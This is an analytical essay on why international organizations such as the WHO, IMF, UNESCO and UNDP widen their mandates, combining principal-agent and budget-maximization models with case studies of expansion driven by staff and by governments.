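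Money from separate funders helps explain the recovery. Voluntary contributions, most of which donors earmark, rose from 40 percent of the WHO's budget in 1980 to more than 70 percent in 2011. Governments used these contributions as a means of control, since a donor can stop paying for a program it dislikes. But each donor controls only its own money. By 2014 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation was giving $256 million a year, not far below the United States' $300 million, so the organization no longer had to shrink when one government cut its contribution. In the three-government example, the government at 10 could pay for its favorite projects itself and bring scope back toward 9 after the majority had cut it to 4.

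The Commission and the WHO differed in monitoring, fragmentation and funding, and one dispute lasted months while the other lasted decades, so comparing the two cases can't show which difference mattered most. Formal hiring rules are an unlikely explanation, because *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* found that both the EU and the WHO have always been able to recruit staff without governments' explicit approval. The evidence on the Commission consists largely of threats, which may have helped end the dispute or only coincided with its end.

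### Can one powerful government do the job alone?

Critics of this emphasis on voting rules argue that a dominant government can still discipline an organization informally. The WHO's history gives their argument some support. By 1967 developing countries had the votes to keep raising the budget, but the director-general agreed with the main donors to limit its annual growth because he feared losing their money. When the Palestine Liberation Organization applied to join in 1989, the United States threatened to withhold its contribution, a quarter of the budget, and Director-General Nakajima persuaded the members to accept a compromise. Winter (2025), in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, cites similar evidence from studies in which the Bank gave friends of the United States fewer and more lenient loan conditions.

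Other evidence suggests that the great powers were not directing the development banks. Lyne, Nielson and Tierney (2009), in *Controlling Coalitions*, report that the banks greatly increased their lending for health, education and safety nets after 1985, although those powers' views on social policy barely changed between 1980 and 2000. Denly (2021), in *Multilateral Foreign Aid*, argues that governments find it especially hard to control long-term work such as development lending.

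Informal power probably works best against a single, visible decision that the dominant government cares about intensely, such as Palestinian membership. Threatening a quarter of the WHO's budget over guidelines on drug quality would have been disproportionate, and the staff presumably knew it. When a mandate grows through many small steps, the one government that could stop it may never object strongly enough to act.

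### Does growth that divided governments permit count as agent-driven?

Disagreement among governments makes it easier for staff to expand, but doesn't give them a reason to want to. The same is true when expansion is hard to correct. In the example, the staff expanded to 9 because they wanted to, which is a reason to call the growth agent-driven. But the governments' disagreement was also necessary. If the government at 10 had wanted 4 instead, all three would have voted for a cut.

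Divided governments may have no shared preference against which to measure agency slack, so a more useful test is whether they would have ordered the work, under their own voting rule, if someone had proposed it beforehand. At the WTO, governments had already declined to let outsiders submit arguments, so the judges' decision to accept such arguments was agent-driven even though the United States approved. The code on breast-milk substitutes was a joint product. WHO and UNICEF staff worked on it for years, but they could not have adopted it themselves, and the assembly voted for it. The record doesn't show which side wanted it more. Work that a single donor requests and pays for is principal-driven, even if most of the other members would have voted against it.

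The SARS warnings are harder to classify because governments approved of them afterward. The staff had been asking for wider powers to report disease since 1995, and governments were still revising the regulations when the epidemic began. Their later approval shows that they came to accept the expansion, but not that they would have ordered it. If later approval were enough to make growth principal-driven, almost every expansion that lasted would qualify. The warnings are better counted as agent-driven, though most governments turned out to want what the staff were doing.

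## Do institutions expand to gain budget, staff and autonomy?

The best-known explanation of why staff would want to expand an organization's work is that officials want bigger budgets. The economist William Niskanen, then a defense analyst, proposed it in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials pursue their own interests. Economists at the time usually assumed that officials acted selflessly to correct market failures, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013).

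Officials can't keep a profit as a company's owner can, but Niskanen argued that their salary, reputation, power, patronage and ability to change things all grow with their bureau's total budget. Even an official who cares little about money and a lot about the public interest would therefore want a larger budget.

### How a bureau can double its output

In Niskanen's model, a sponsor such as a legislature pays a bureau a lump sum for a promised amount of output, Q. The sponsor values that output at aQ − bQ², so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose that every unit costs c to produce. (Niskanen also let the unit cost rise with output, which this version leaves out to keep the algebra short.) The net benefit is the value minus the cost:

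(a − c)Q − bQ²

This is largest when one more unit would add nothing to it, which happens when a − c − 2bQ = 0. So the efficient output is (a − c)/2b.

The bureau wants the largest budget it can get. The sponsor will pay at most what Q units are worth to the sponsor, aQ − bQ², so the bureau wants to produce more as long as that amount is rising. It has to stop when the budget just covers its costs, where aQ − bQ² = cQ. Output is then (a − c)/b, twice the efficient level.

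With a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, the efficient output is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 to the sponsor and cost 1,200, for a net benefit of 400. The bureau produces 40 units, which are worth 2,400 and cost the same, so the net benefit is zero. The fortieth unit is worth only about 20 to the sponsor but costs 60. The sponsor still accepts the offer because it is no worse off than with nothing.

The doubling holds only while the sponsor's valuation is still rising. In this example, the valuation peaks at a/2b, or 50 units. If each unit cost 30 instead of 60, the bureau could cover its costs at up to 70 units, but it would stop at 50 because producing more would reduce its budget. It would receive 2,500 and need only 1,500, leaving 1,000 to spend on unnecessary staff or other comforts.

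At that peak, producing more of the same service brings in no more money. Niskanen expected officials in this position to spend much of their time promoting their work to persuade the sponsor to value it more highly. They could also widen the mandate by finding a new service that the sponsor would pay for separately. But this extends his model, which concerns how much a bureau produces, not the range of its work.

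### Is the sponsor really so passive?

The sponsor in this model doesn't know what a unit costs, and it can only accept or reject the bureau's offer. If it knew that a unit cost 60 and could choose the quantity, it would order 20 units for 1,200.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, kept the assumptions that a bureau's costs are hidden and that its official wants the largest possible budget, but gave the legislature a more active part. Suppose a legislative committee says that it will pay a flat price per unit and decide for itself how many units to buy, and that a price of 50 would bring the bureau the largest budget. If each unit costs 60, the bureau has to ask for 60 to cover its costs, and the committee buys 20 units, the efficient number. If each unit costs only 30, the bureau asks for 50 and the committee buys 25 units, although 35 would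 be efficient. A bureau that wants the largest possible budget can therefore produce too little.

The committee does better still if it hides how much it values the service and makes the bureau say first how much it would supply at each price. The bureau then does best by offering as much as it can afford to supply at each price, which reveals its true costs. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, also found that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau has the bargaining power to charge its sponsor the full value of every successive unit.

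Whether a sponsor can buy by the unit depends on the work. Miller and Moe mention a committee that could order as many Harrier jets as it liked at $4.6 million each. A unit of IMF advice on governance is much harder to define, let alone price, so hidden costs are a more plausible assumption there.

The outcome also depends on what happens if the sponsor refuses. Niskanen's original model assumes that the sponsor then gets nothing. Suppose instead that a refusal leaves last year's arrangement of 10 units for 600 in place. The sponsor already gets a net benefit of 300 from that arrangement, so it will accept at most 30 units. If last year's arrangement was 20 units for 1,200, the bureau can't expand.

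Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied this effect in school districts in Oregon and New York. In districts where the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools running, spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher than where the fallback was large enough. In *A Reassessment* (1996), Niskanen called these studies probably the strongest evidence for the general theory. They show that take-it-or-leave-it offers can raise spending. But the offers came from school boards, which are political bodies, so the studies don't show that career officials caused the increase.

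### Do officials gain from larger budgets?

In the same essay, Niskanen wrote that the original theory was incomplete and in an important sense wrong. Later research had found only a weak link between officials' salaries and the size or growth of their bureau's budget. Officials who can move to another agency also have less reason to enlarge their own. Niskanen suspected that his years of defense work had influenced the theory, since military officers can win promotion only within their own service.

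Niskanen now assumed that officials want a large discretionary budget, an idea Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had proposed in 1974. The discretionary budget is the difference between what a bureau receives and the least it could spend to produce what its sponsor expects. Officials can use it for extra staff, equipment and better offices, but they also have to share it with the politicians who oversee them, for example by placing jobs and contracts where those politicians want them.

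The revision greatly changes the prediction. With the same numbers as before, the discretionary budget is 100Q − Q² − 60Q. This equals the net benefit, so both are largest at 20 units. A bureau that can make take-it-or-leave-it offers will produce this efficient amount, charge 1,600 for it and keep 400 after covering its costs. An official who cares about both output and spare money would choose an output between 20 and 40 units.

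| What the bureau wants and how it bargains | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Sponsor's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total budget, take-it-or-leave-it offer | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Largest discretionary budget, take-it-or-leave-it offer | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Largest total budget, flat price per unit | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |

So the revised theory mainly explains waste. It implies that officials have a reason to take on a new task only if the task brings in more money than it costs, because a poorly funded task would use up money they could have spent as they liked.

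*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects evidence on the original theory. The evidence broadly supports the claim that officials ask for larger budgets, but there is less support for the claims that they gain much personally or usually get what they ask for. Niskanen considered one of its chapters, Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, the fullest summary of the statistical results. By one estimate, the public's demand for services explains only about half of the growth in US government spending. But Niskanen conceded that none of these tests can separate the influence of officials from that of politicians.

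Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) found from survey data that senior US federal officials tended to want less government spending than the general public did, even on subjects their own departments handled. This doesn't refute Niskanen, because an official might hold that view and still fight for the department's budget each year. But it suggests that officials may do so more because it is part of the job than because they personally want to.

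Niskanen also came to doubt that anyone could divide the blame for waste between the bureau and the legislature, and wrote that trying to do so is like asking which blade of a pair of scissors does the cutting. Real spending per pupil in American public schools rose by 40 percent in the 1980s without better graduation rates or test results. If politicians tolerate such visible waste for years, it presumably serves some political purpose.

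### Interesting work and undisputed territory

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in the 1980s and early 1990s that senior officials often have little reason to push for bigger budgets. The few people at the top do most of the work and take most of the political risk, but everyone in the department benefits if its budget grows, including those who did nothing to help. Much of the money may also go straight to contractors, welfare claimants or local governments without benefiting the officials who administer it.

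Senior officials can improve their working lives more reliably by changing what their department does. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping. They prefer small units close to political power, where they can work on policy with able colleagues, and are happy to pass routine work to others. From 1988 the British government moved work such as vehicle licensing and benefit payments from core departments to separate executive agencies. Dunleavy's theory can explain why senior civil servants didn't fight harder against losing so many staff, which is puzzling if they wanted the largest possible organization. But ministers ordered the change, so it isn't clear evidence that officials wanted it.

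James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies value autonomy above growth. By autonomy he mainly meant an undisputed area of work, with few rivals, few outside constraints and staff who have a clear idea of what their job is. Money can help protect such an area, but executives may turn down a new task, even a funded one, if it would bring in a competing agency, divide the agency's supporters or distract its staff from what they do well.

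In Wilson's best-known case, director J. Edgar Hoover kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) out of drug enforcement for decades, although the work would have justified many more agents. Drug cases would have exposed agents to large amounts of cash and close dealings with criminals, and a corruption scandal could have destroyed the public reputation that the bureau's independence depended on. In 1982, ten years after Hoover's death, the attorney general gave the FBI authority over drug crimes alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration.

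A simple wish for a bigger budget does not easily explain the case. The discretionary version fits better, since a scandal could later have lost the bureau a lot of money and freedom. But a theory that counts every future risk as a loss can explain almost any refusal, so it needs independent evidence of what the officials feared. Hoover was also one unusually powerful person, and other executives have cut their own agencies out of conviction.

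### Do international organizations grow to serve their staff?

According to *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (Dreher and Lang, 2016), the economists Roland Vaubel and Bruno Frey extended this approach to international organizations in the mid-1980s. They treated international officials as people with their own interests, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at states. They also had reason to expect governments to control these officials less tightly than officials at home. A government that monitors an international organization does all the work but shares the savings with every other member, so each government is tempted to leave the monitoring to others.

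Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007), in *Staff growth in international organizations*, tested the idea with staff numbers recorded between 1950 and 2001. In 24 organizations, staff grew by an average of 3.2 percent a year and membership by 2.5 percent. Civilian government employment in 18 industrialized countries grew by 2.1 percent a year over a similar period. Vaubel and colleagues also cite earlier findings that after-tax pay at several international organizations was at least 50 percent higher than for comparable national officials. High pay gives staff a strong reason to protect their jobs, but not necessarily to seek more staff.

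If monitoring weakens as members join, the theory predicts that staff will grow faster than membership. In the simplest statistical model, a 1 percent increase in membership went with a 1.36 percent increase in staff. But both staff and membership rose for most of the period, and two rising series can look related even if neither affects the other. When Vaubel and colleagues allowed for a general trend over time, the figure fell to 1.02, and when they allowed for the previous years' staff numbers, it fell below 1. Even a figure above 1 wouldn't prove that monitoring had weakened, because coordination can take more work in a larger organization.

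Growth also varied widely between organizations. The IMF's staff grew from 444 in 1950 to 2,976 in 2001, while UNESCO had slightly fewer staff in 1999 than in 1963, although its membership had risen from 109 to 188. Across the organizations with long enough records, staff growth slowed from 4.6 percent a year before 1985 to 1.2 percent afterward, and several shrank. Vaubel and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to the United States, which under the Reagan administration left UNESCO and cut its contributions to bodies such as the FAO and the WHO. They conclude that there is no "iron law" of bureaucratic growth. The slowdown supports the view that weak monitoring lets organizations grow, since it came when the largest contributor took more interest, and it shows that a determined government could restrain many of them at once.

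The study's biggest difficulty is separating growth that staff sought from growth that came with tasks governments assigned. For a few organizations, the researchers could count outputs, such as IMF loan agreements. For most of the others, they looked for periods when staff numbers differed from a simple model's predictions, then looked for a change in tasks that could explain the difference. An earlier version, *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2003), analyzed each organization separately and found that these task measures never had a significant effect. Past staff numbers helped to predict current ones in 14 of the 24 organizations. In the 2007 version, which pooled the organizations, most of the task measures did matter, but that result largely disappeared once the model included past staff numbers. Permanent contracts alone would make staff numbers persist from year to year,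 regardless of what staff or governments wanted.

Vaubel also looked for self-interest in the timing of loans. IMF members periodically review their quotas, the subscriptions that supply most of the Fund's own resources. Officials who want a larger increase have a reason to lend more before a review, so that the existing money looks inadequate. In 1991 Vaubel found that IMF lending varied with the date of the next quota review. In 1996 he reported a similar pattern at the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, where lending grew faster as the next round of donor contributions approached.

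This evidence is more specific than the evidence on staff, because it concerns moments when officials have the most to gain. But governments may time a review to follow a surge in demand for loans, in which case the need for money would drive both the review and the lending. Borrowers also have to want the loans, and member governments have to approve them. Dreher and Lang cite evidence that IMF lending rises before elections in borrowing countries, and that countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council get more IMF and World Bank programs. Both the governments that borrow and those that approve the loans evidently use the lending for their own purposes. More lending is also not the same as a wider mandate, although it might give an organization the money to support one.

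### Which tasks an institution would seek

The theories differ in which tasks they predict an institution will accept. Officials who wanted only a larger total budget would take any task that paid for itself, and would care little where the money came from or how tedious the work was. Officials with the other motives would be more selective.

| Task on offer | Officials want a larger total budget | Senior officials want interesting work | Officials want autonomy |
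|---|---|---|---|
| A large routine program with its own funds | Seek it | Pass it to another body | Seek it if there is no rival |
| Policy advice to governments, with little new money | Show little interest | Seek it | Seek it if it doesn't invite tighter control |
| A well-funded program run jointly with a rival | Seek it | Seek the policy work and leave the rest | Resist it |

An official who wants a large discretionary budget would care about the gap between funding and cost, and so would prefer tasks whose costs outsiders find hard to judge. An official with any of these motives would have reason to avoid a dull, unfunded duty that distracts staff from their main work. When an organization takes on such a duty anyway, pressure from governments becomes a more likely explanation.

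A simple budget motive doesn't explain the IMF's wider agenda well, because the Fund took it on while its budget was tight. Managers may have hoped that money would follow, but the new subjects also offered them interesting policy work and the attention of powerful governments. Liu's account of anticipatory expansion combines these motives. The six agencies that objected to a joint AIDS program look more like Wilson's FBI, since they were defending work they already controlled.

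Refusals of new tasks would be the best evidence for telling these motives apart, because growth is compatible with nearly all the motives. Refusals are also the hardest evidence to find, because an executive who doesn't want a task will often discourage governments from proposing it, which leaves no vote or budget request to record the refusal.

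## Expansion through expertise, belief and leadership

Officials may also widen an organization's work because they think they can't do their job properly otherwise. Barnett and Finnemore (1999) set out this explanation in detail in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*. They accepted that officials care about money and territory but doubted that these explain most of what they want. For example, many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe had opposed those bodies' recent expansion. NATO's expansion largely meant admitting new countries, so the example is more about size than mandates, but a simple budget motive does not easily explain the officials' opposition.

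In this account, professional training shapes what officials want. Doctors learn to value life above all else and economists learn to value efficiency, and an organization that hires mostly from one profession tends to take on its outlook. Cortell and Peterson add that officials on loan from national governments are less likely to share such an outlook, and therefore less likely to form aims of their own. Even professional staff feel some pressure to follow governments' wishes, because they know the organization depends on governments for its money and existence.

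### How doing a job well makes it bigger

Barnett and Finnemore build on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that bureaucracies have power because people accept decisions based on general rules and because politicians depend on officials' specialized knowledge. The rules and the knowledge also make officials look like neutral servants, which makes it harder to notice when they are making policy.

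Officials use this authority partly to define terms. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) strongly influences who counts as a refugee, and so who gets protection. Development organizations helped decide what "development" means. Once the word covered rural life, basic needs and the structure of the economy, these organizations had grounds to advise on monetary policy and family planning. "Security" had meant safety from invading armies, but UN officials argued that it also included protection from poverty, environmental damage and a person's own government. An organization with such a word in its charter can take on much more work without anyone amending the text.

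Officials also find that one task requires another. The UN and the European Union trained police in non-Western countries because they believed Western policing would help democracy. But a professional police force needs courts to try the people it arrests and prisons to hold them. The courts need trained lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law. So a program to train police grows into one to rebuild a country's legal system.

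No one in this chain has to want a larger budget. Each step follows from taking the previous one seriously, and there is no obvious place to stop, since courts also need public money and a government that obeys them. Barnett and Finnemore wrote in *Rules for the World* (2004) that conscientious officials soon find they need to "reach outside the narrow compartments in which we place them" (quoted in Hall, 2024, *Moving beyond Mandates*). The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1949, when it inferred the UN's powers from what the UN needed to do its job.

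Critics can reply that powerful governments mostly favor the norms these organizations spread, so the organizations may only be doing what those governments want. Barnett and Finnemore concede that this is sometimes true, and that Western interests partly explain police training. But they cite research showing that organizations promoted policies on human rights, weapons and the environment that strong states did not at first support. They also observe that officials may believe they are acting on their organization's own values, though this belief is evidence only of their motives and doesn't show who could have stopped them.

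Barnett and Finnemore's theory offers a reason for organizations to expand, which principal-agent theory has to assume. Their theory is less useful for predicting which organizations will grow, because they aim to explain why such behavior is possible or likely, and they illustrate their argument without testing it.

### Which bureaucratic failings widen a mandate?

Barnett and Finnemore also describe five "pathologies", ways a bureaucracy's own culture leads it to defeat its stated goals. They define these by the damage done, so a pathology need not involve growth.

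Bureaucratic universalism, the habit of applying general rules where they don't fit, mainly makes an institution's work worse. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly as it had in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been overspending. It later admitted that these policies had made matters worse. Stabilizing currencies was already the IMF's job, so choosing the wrong remedy did not expand its mandate.

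Barnett and Finnemore use the term "irrationality of rationalization" for cases in which procedures become ends in themselves. UN officials rebuilding countries after wars came to treat an election as the sign of success, and held elections even where evidence suggested it was too early. When the UN took on conflicts inside countries, it sent peacekeepers trained to stand between two national armies. The UN had already taken on the new task, and its old habits then made it worse at the work. Such habits might even narrow an organization's work, because staff can neglect problems for which they have no procedure.

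Cultural contestation is conflict between parts of an organization that understand its purpose differently. In Bosnia, some UN officials prioritized neutrality while others prioritized aid and the protection of civilians, which led to contradictory policies. Managers might settle such a conflict by giving each side its own program, which would widen the mandate. But internal conflict can also hold an organization back. UNHCR's lawyers insisted on refugees' rights when its regional bureaus were willing to risk returning people to unstable countries.

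Insulation from criticism can expand an organization's work and also make it worse. Organizations tend to become insulated when their staff share the same training and outsiders can't easily measure results. The anthropologist James Ferguson found that the World Bank's description of Lesotho bore little resemblance to those of historians, geographers and demographers, but presented exactly the problems that the Bank knew how to solve. Staff who see the world this way will find a need for their services almost anywhere, and without good feedback they have little reason to give up work that fails.

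Normalization of deviance is the pathology most likely to widen a mandate. Barnett and Finnemore took the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Officials make a small exception to a rule after weighing the risk. They repeat it until it becomes normal procedure, and staff who arrive later may not know that anyone thought it dangerous. Because no one decides on the larger change, governments never get a proposal they could reject.

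UNHCR may be an example. Before 1980 it regarded returning home as one of three solutions for refugees, and insisted that any return be safe and voluntary. Over the years it began to weigh these conditions against other goals, such as building peace, and involuntary returns, which its own rules had once excluded, became more frequent. But Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of this process in an international organization, and offered UNHCR only as a case that came to mind. UNHCR's regional bureaus also wanted to satisfy member governments, so the staff may not have been the main cause of the change.

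### How UNESCO entered bioethics

Barnett and Finnemore argued in their 2004 book that international officials often describe problems and their solutions in ways that call for their own organization to do more. Littoz-Monnet (2017), in *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics*, quotes this claim and examines how UNESCO took up the ethics of medicine and biology. Littoz-Monnet explains in the Graduate Institute's *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020) that no UN agency had a mandate for the subject at the outset.

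UNESCO's director-general in the late 1980s, Federico Mayor, was a biochemist. Genetics was advancing quickly in the United States, where people were trying to patent the human genome, and Mayor feared that the genome would become an object of commerce. UNESCO's constitution requires it to promote respect for human rights through education, science and culture, so its officials presented bioethics as a question of human rights so that it would fall under the existing mandate and they wouldn't need a new one.

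Drafting an international text on the human genome required people who understood genetics, so in 1993 UNESCO set up an International Bioethics Committee of 36 outside experts to work out how to do it. Most members were scientists, including several Nobel Prize winners. Some were lawyers, and very few were specialists in ethics. Governments nominated candidates, but the director-general made the final choice and prepared the committee's agenda in consultation with its leaders.

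The committee drafted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which UNESCO adopted in 1997. UNESCO created a second committee, made up of government representatives, only in 1998. In 2003 UNESCO adopted a declaration on genetic data, and its new director-general made the ethics of science and technology one of its five priorities. In 2005 it adopted a general declaration on bioethics and began helping governments set up national bioethics committees, which gave it allies inside member countries. It had helped create 14 of these committees by the time of Littoz-Monnet's study.

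The experts gave UNESCO prestige as well as knowledge. Handing moral questions to scientists also made them look technical, which kept political argument out of the drafting. Michèle Jean, a former president of the committee, told Littoz-Monnet that leaving the text to experts "gave an independent, depoliticized reading of the issue". Officials acted as if the work followed naturally from the global nature of the problem, and never announced that they were taking over a new field. Littoz-Monnet calls this tactic naturalization in the Graduate Institute interview.

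Some outsiders objected anyway. Shetty reported for the news site SciDev.Net that John Williams, the ethics director of the World Medical Association, said UNESCO had no expertise in bioethics and that the subject belonged to the WHO. Andorno, a committee member who had helped draft the 2005 declaration, publicly answered the charge that UNESCO had exceeded its mandate. By then the WHO had its own ethics department, created in 2002, and the FAO had formed an expert panel. One organization's move into a field may therefore encourage others to follow.

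In Barnett and Finnemore's account, experts inside an organization notice connections that lead them to new work. UNESCO's leaders reversed this order by choosing the work first and bringing in the expertise afterward. A lack of competence in a subject therefore does little to stop an organization from entering it. The strategic use of experts does not prove that the officials were insincere, since Mayor may have truly feared the sale of human genes.

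The history is good evidence that UNESCO's staff started this expansion, though much of it comes from interviews with people who took part. Governments showed little interest in international bioethics standards when the work began, and they gave up little by accepting the declarations, which are not binding. Staff might have had much less success with binding rules or a subject governments already cared about.

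### How the UN Development Programme took up climate change

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) had a more obvious reason to enter its new field, climate adaptation, yet it hesitated for longer. Adaptation means helping countries cope with the effects of climate change, whereas mitigation means reducing emissions. To study how UNDP took up this work, Hall conducted over fifty interviews between 2009 and 2013, mostly with UNDP staff and government representatives, and searched board decisions and leaders' speeches from 2000 to 2016. The history covers five administrators, as UNDP calls its heads.

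When governments created UNDP in 1965, they gave it no environmental task, and it supported projects such as the development of Ghana's gold industry. William Draper, a former Wall Street banker who led the agency from 1986 to 1993, thought environmental damage would become a bigger problem and a source of future business. Around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments launched the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a trust fund for environmental projects in developing countries. UNDP helped design it and was one of only three agencies with access to its $1.2 billion. Draper set up UNDP's first environmental unit, which dealt with the fund.

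The next administrator, James Gustave Speth, was a committed environmentalist. He encouraged governments to change UNDP's direction, and in 1996 their representatives on its executive board put sustainability at the center of the agency's mission. The trust fund gave UNDP more than $150 million between 1994 and 1997. Because this money was separate from the core budget, the environmental unit could keep working even without the board's support, but the unit also had little influence over the rest of UNDP.

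Mark Malloch-Brown narrowed UNDP's work after he took over in 1999. The agency was short of core funding, and he thought it was spread too thinly over subjects that other UN agencies already covered. He wanted it to concentrate on poverty and governance. He disbanded the forestry program, ended posts in transport and sustainable development, and set out to cut policy staff at headquarters from 250 to fewer than 120. By 2001 the agency had moved 98 people to the field. The board broadly supported him and in 2000 dropped the environment as a core priority. It restored the environment as a priority in 2002, but without core funds.

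Environmental work continued because the GEF still funded it. Managers encouraged staff to develop as many projects as the fund was likely to approve. Malloch-Brown accepted climate projects as long as they paid for themselves, roughly as Niskanen's revised theory of budgets would predict. This created a gap between UNDP's official priorities and the work of its environmental staff.

Kemal Derviş, an economist and former Turkish minister, became administrator in 2005. Climate change was not an early priority for him either, and he gave no major speech on it in his first year. He asked his staff for a rigorous analysis of how it would affect development. Then, in 2006, the British government published the Stern Review, which warned that climate change was a grave threat to developing countries.

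By 2007 Derviş was calling global warming "a threat to human development as a whole" and no longer just an environmental issue. UNDP's *Human Development Report* made the same case at length that year. This argument linked climate change to the agency's existing mandate. If droughts and storms undo progress against poverty, an agency that fights poverty has a reason to prepare countries for them. Derviş presented a climate strategy to the board in 2007, and in 2008 the board endorsed a plan that included adaptation among UNDP's official tasks.

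More money was also becoming available for adaptation. In 2001 governments had agreed to create three climate funds, and in 2008 Japan gave UNDP $92.1 million for adaptation programs in 20 African countries. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who became UNDP's administrator in 2009, made climate change one of its top priorities and lobbied governments for more funding. The agency sent 26 climate specialists to its offices in the least developed countries. In 2010 the board called on UNDP to keep playing a central role in linking climate change to development. UNDP had no adaptation projects in the early 2000s, but by October 2013 it had 193 under way.

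### Who led the change at UNDP?

Hall concludes that UNDP's administrators led and governments followed. The board's public records contain no sign that governments wanted to move the agency into adaptation, and none of Hall's interviewees emphasized governments' role. Administrators attend board meetings but can't vote, so they had to persuade governments to approve their plans. The board accepted both Malloch-Brown's cuts and the growth under Derviş and Clark. If governments were directing UNDP, their wishes would have had to change at about the same times as its leadership. That is possible, particularly if they favored candidates who shared their views, but Hall's explanation is simpler.

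Hall had no access to records of UNDP's private meetings with individual governments and concedes that some governments may have pushed for adaptation in those meetings. The interviews can't settle the matter, because people who helped build a program may remember it as their own idea.

Even if there were no private requests, governments did a lot to make the expansion possible. They created the climate funds but no new organization to carry out adaptation projects, so existing agencies were the obvious candidates. Hall thinks it unlikely that UNDP would have developed almost 200 projects without the new money. The growth under Derviş and Clark therefore looks like anticipatory expansion, because UNDP's leaders chose, without orders, to take on some of the work that governments wanted done and were increasingly willing to fund.

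But money doesn't explain everything. Governments agreed to create the three climate funds in 2001, but Malloch-Brown, who stayed until 2005, did not make adaptation part of UNDP's mandate. The effect of leadership is also hard to separate from that of public concern, which rose sharply soon after Derviş arrived. Malloch-Brown might have made the same choice as Derviş if he had been leading UNDP in 2007. Speth and Malloch-Brown make a better comparison, because both had access to the GEF and one directly followed the other, yet they took UNDP in opposite directions. However, Malloch-Brown faced a financial crisis, which would have given any leader a reason to cut.

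The UNDP case fits neither simple explanation well. The available evidence suggests that governments mostly approved work that administrators proposed, rather than proposing it themselves. Malloch-Brown also didn't use the trust funds to justify a wider mandate, as we would expect if UNDP always wanted to grow. The agent in the numerical example always wanted a scope of 10, but the scope UNDP's leaders wanted apparently rose under Speth, fell under Malloch-Brown and rose again under Derviş.

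Leaders and their staff may also want different things. Some staff at the International Organization for Migration promoted work on climate change and migration even when their director-general was not fully engaged. Many UNHCR staff, by contrast, were at first reluctant to join debates about "climate refugees". Hall leaves open whether UNDP's administrators got their ideas from their own staff or from campaigners outside the agency.

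## Why governments give new tasks to bodies that already exist

When governments agree on new international work, they often choose an existing agency to do it, as they did when they left climate adaptation projects to UNDP and others. Such an agency already has staff, offices and the legal status to sign contracts and employ people in many countries. A new organization would need a founding agreement, a budget, a head and a headquarters before it could begin the work.

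### What governments save by using an existing body

Suppose a new task is worth 6 to governments as a group. Running it costs 4, and founding an organization to run it costs another 5. Governments would drop the idea if they had to pay the full 9, but they come out 2 ahead if a suitable organization already exists. An existing body therefore gets work that nobody would otherwise have done, as well as work that might have gone to a new rival.

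Each added task can make the next one cheaper. Suppose the next task is worth 3.5 and would once have cost 4 to run. If the organization has since hired specialists and opened field offices, the cost might fall to 3, and governments will assign work they would previously have refused. This can happen even though nobody in the example wants a bigger organization. The process should stop once new tasks interfere with existing ones, as Malloch-Brown thought they had at UNDP. But governments may be slow to notice, because the price of a new program doesn't include the delays it causes to older ones.

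Cost is probably not the only consideration. A new body comes with new seats, so governments arguing over whether to create one are partly arguing over who will be in charge. At the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, governments were designing a mechanism for a "just transition", meaning a shift to clean energy that treats workers and communities fairly. Kung (2026) reports in *Developing nations back two-tier just transition mechanism structure* that Norway, Japan and other developed countries wanted to use existing bodies, and that the United Kingdom and Canada suggested a larger role for the climate convention's secretariat. The main group of developing countries wanted a new structure in which governments would run the policy side.

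Governments do create new organizations when an existing one's rules get in their way, as the OECD's unanimity rule did in the 1970s. They also often create smaller bodies. According to the United Nations, in roughly the past decade they set up more than 60 committees and forums under its main organs and closed more than 50. But these bodies, now over 240 in total, depend on the UN Secretariat for support, so even a new committee adds to an existing organization's work.

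Officials can also build a capability in order to attract work. A development bank that hires climate economists before anyone has asked for climate lending will look like the obvious choice when governments later want it. They may then choose the bank for sensible reasons, and its growth will look like their initiative, although the bank's managers had prepared for it.

### Three governments and a shared bill

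Governments may also assign more work than they collectively want, because they share the cost. Suppose three governments split an organization's costs equally, and each can add one task. Each task costs 3 and is worth 2 to the government that adds it and nothing to the others. A government that adds a task pays 1 and gets 2, so it gains 1, while the other two lose 1 each. If all three add a task, each pays 3 and gets 2, so each loses 1.

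| Other governments that add a task | Result for a government that adds one | Result for a government that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 0 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −2 |

A government is better off by 1 if it adds its task, whatever the others do. All three would benefit if they agreed to add nothing, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

Economists call a shared budget like this a common pool. Each user keeps what it takes out but pays only part of the cost. In 1981 Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen applied the idea to legislators who use national taxes to pay for projects in their own districts. When there are more districts, each pays a smaller share of the bill, so its legislator will want larger projects. If 100 governments split the costs equally, a government would gain from a task worth 2 to it if the task cost less than 200.

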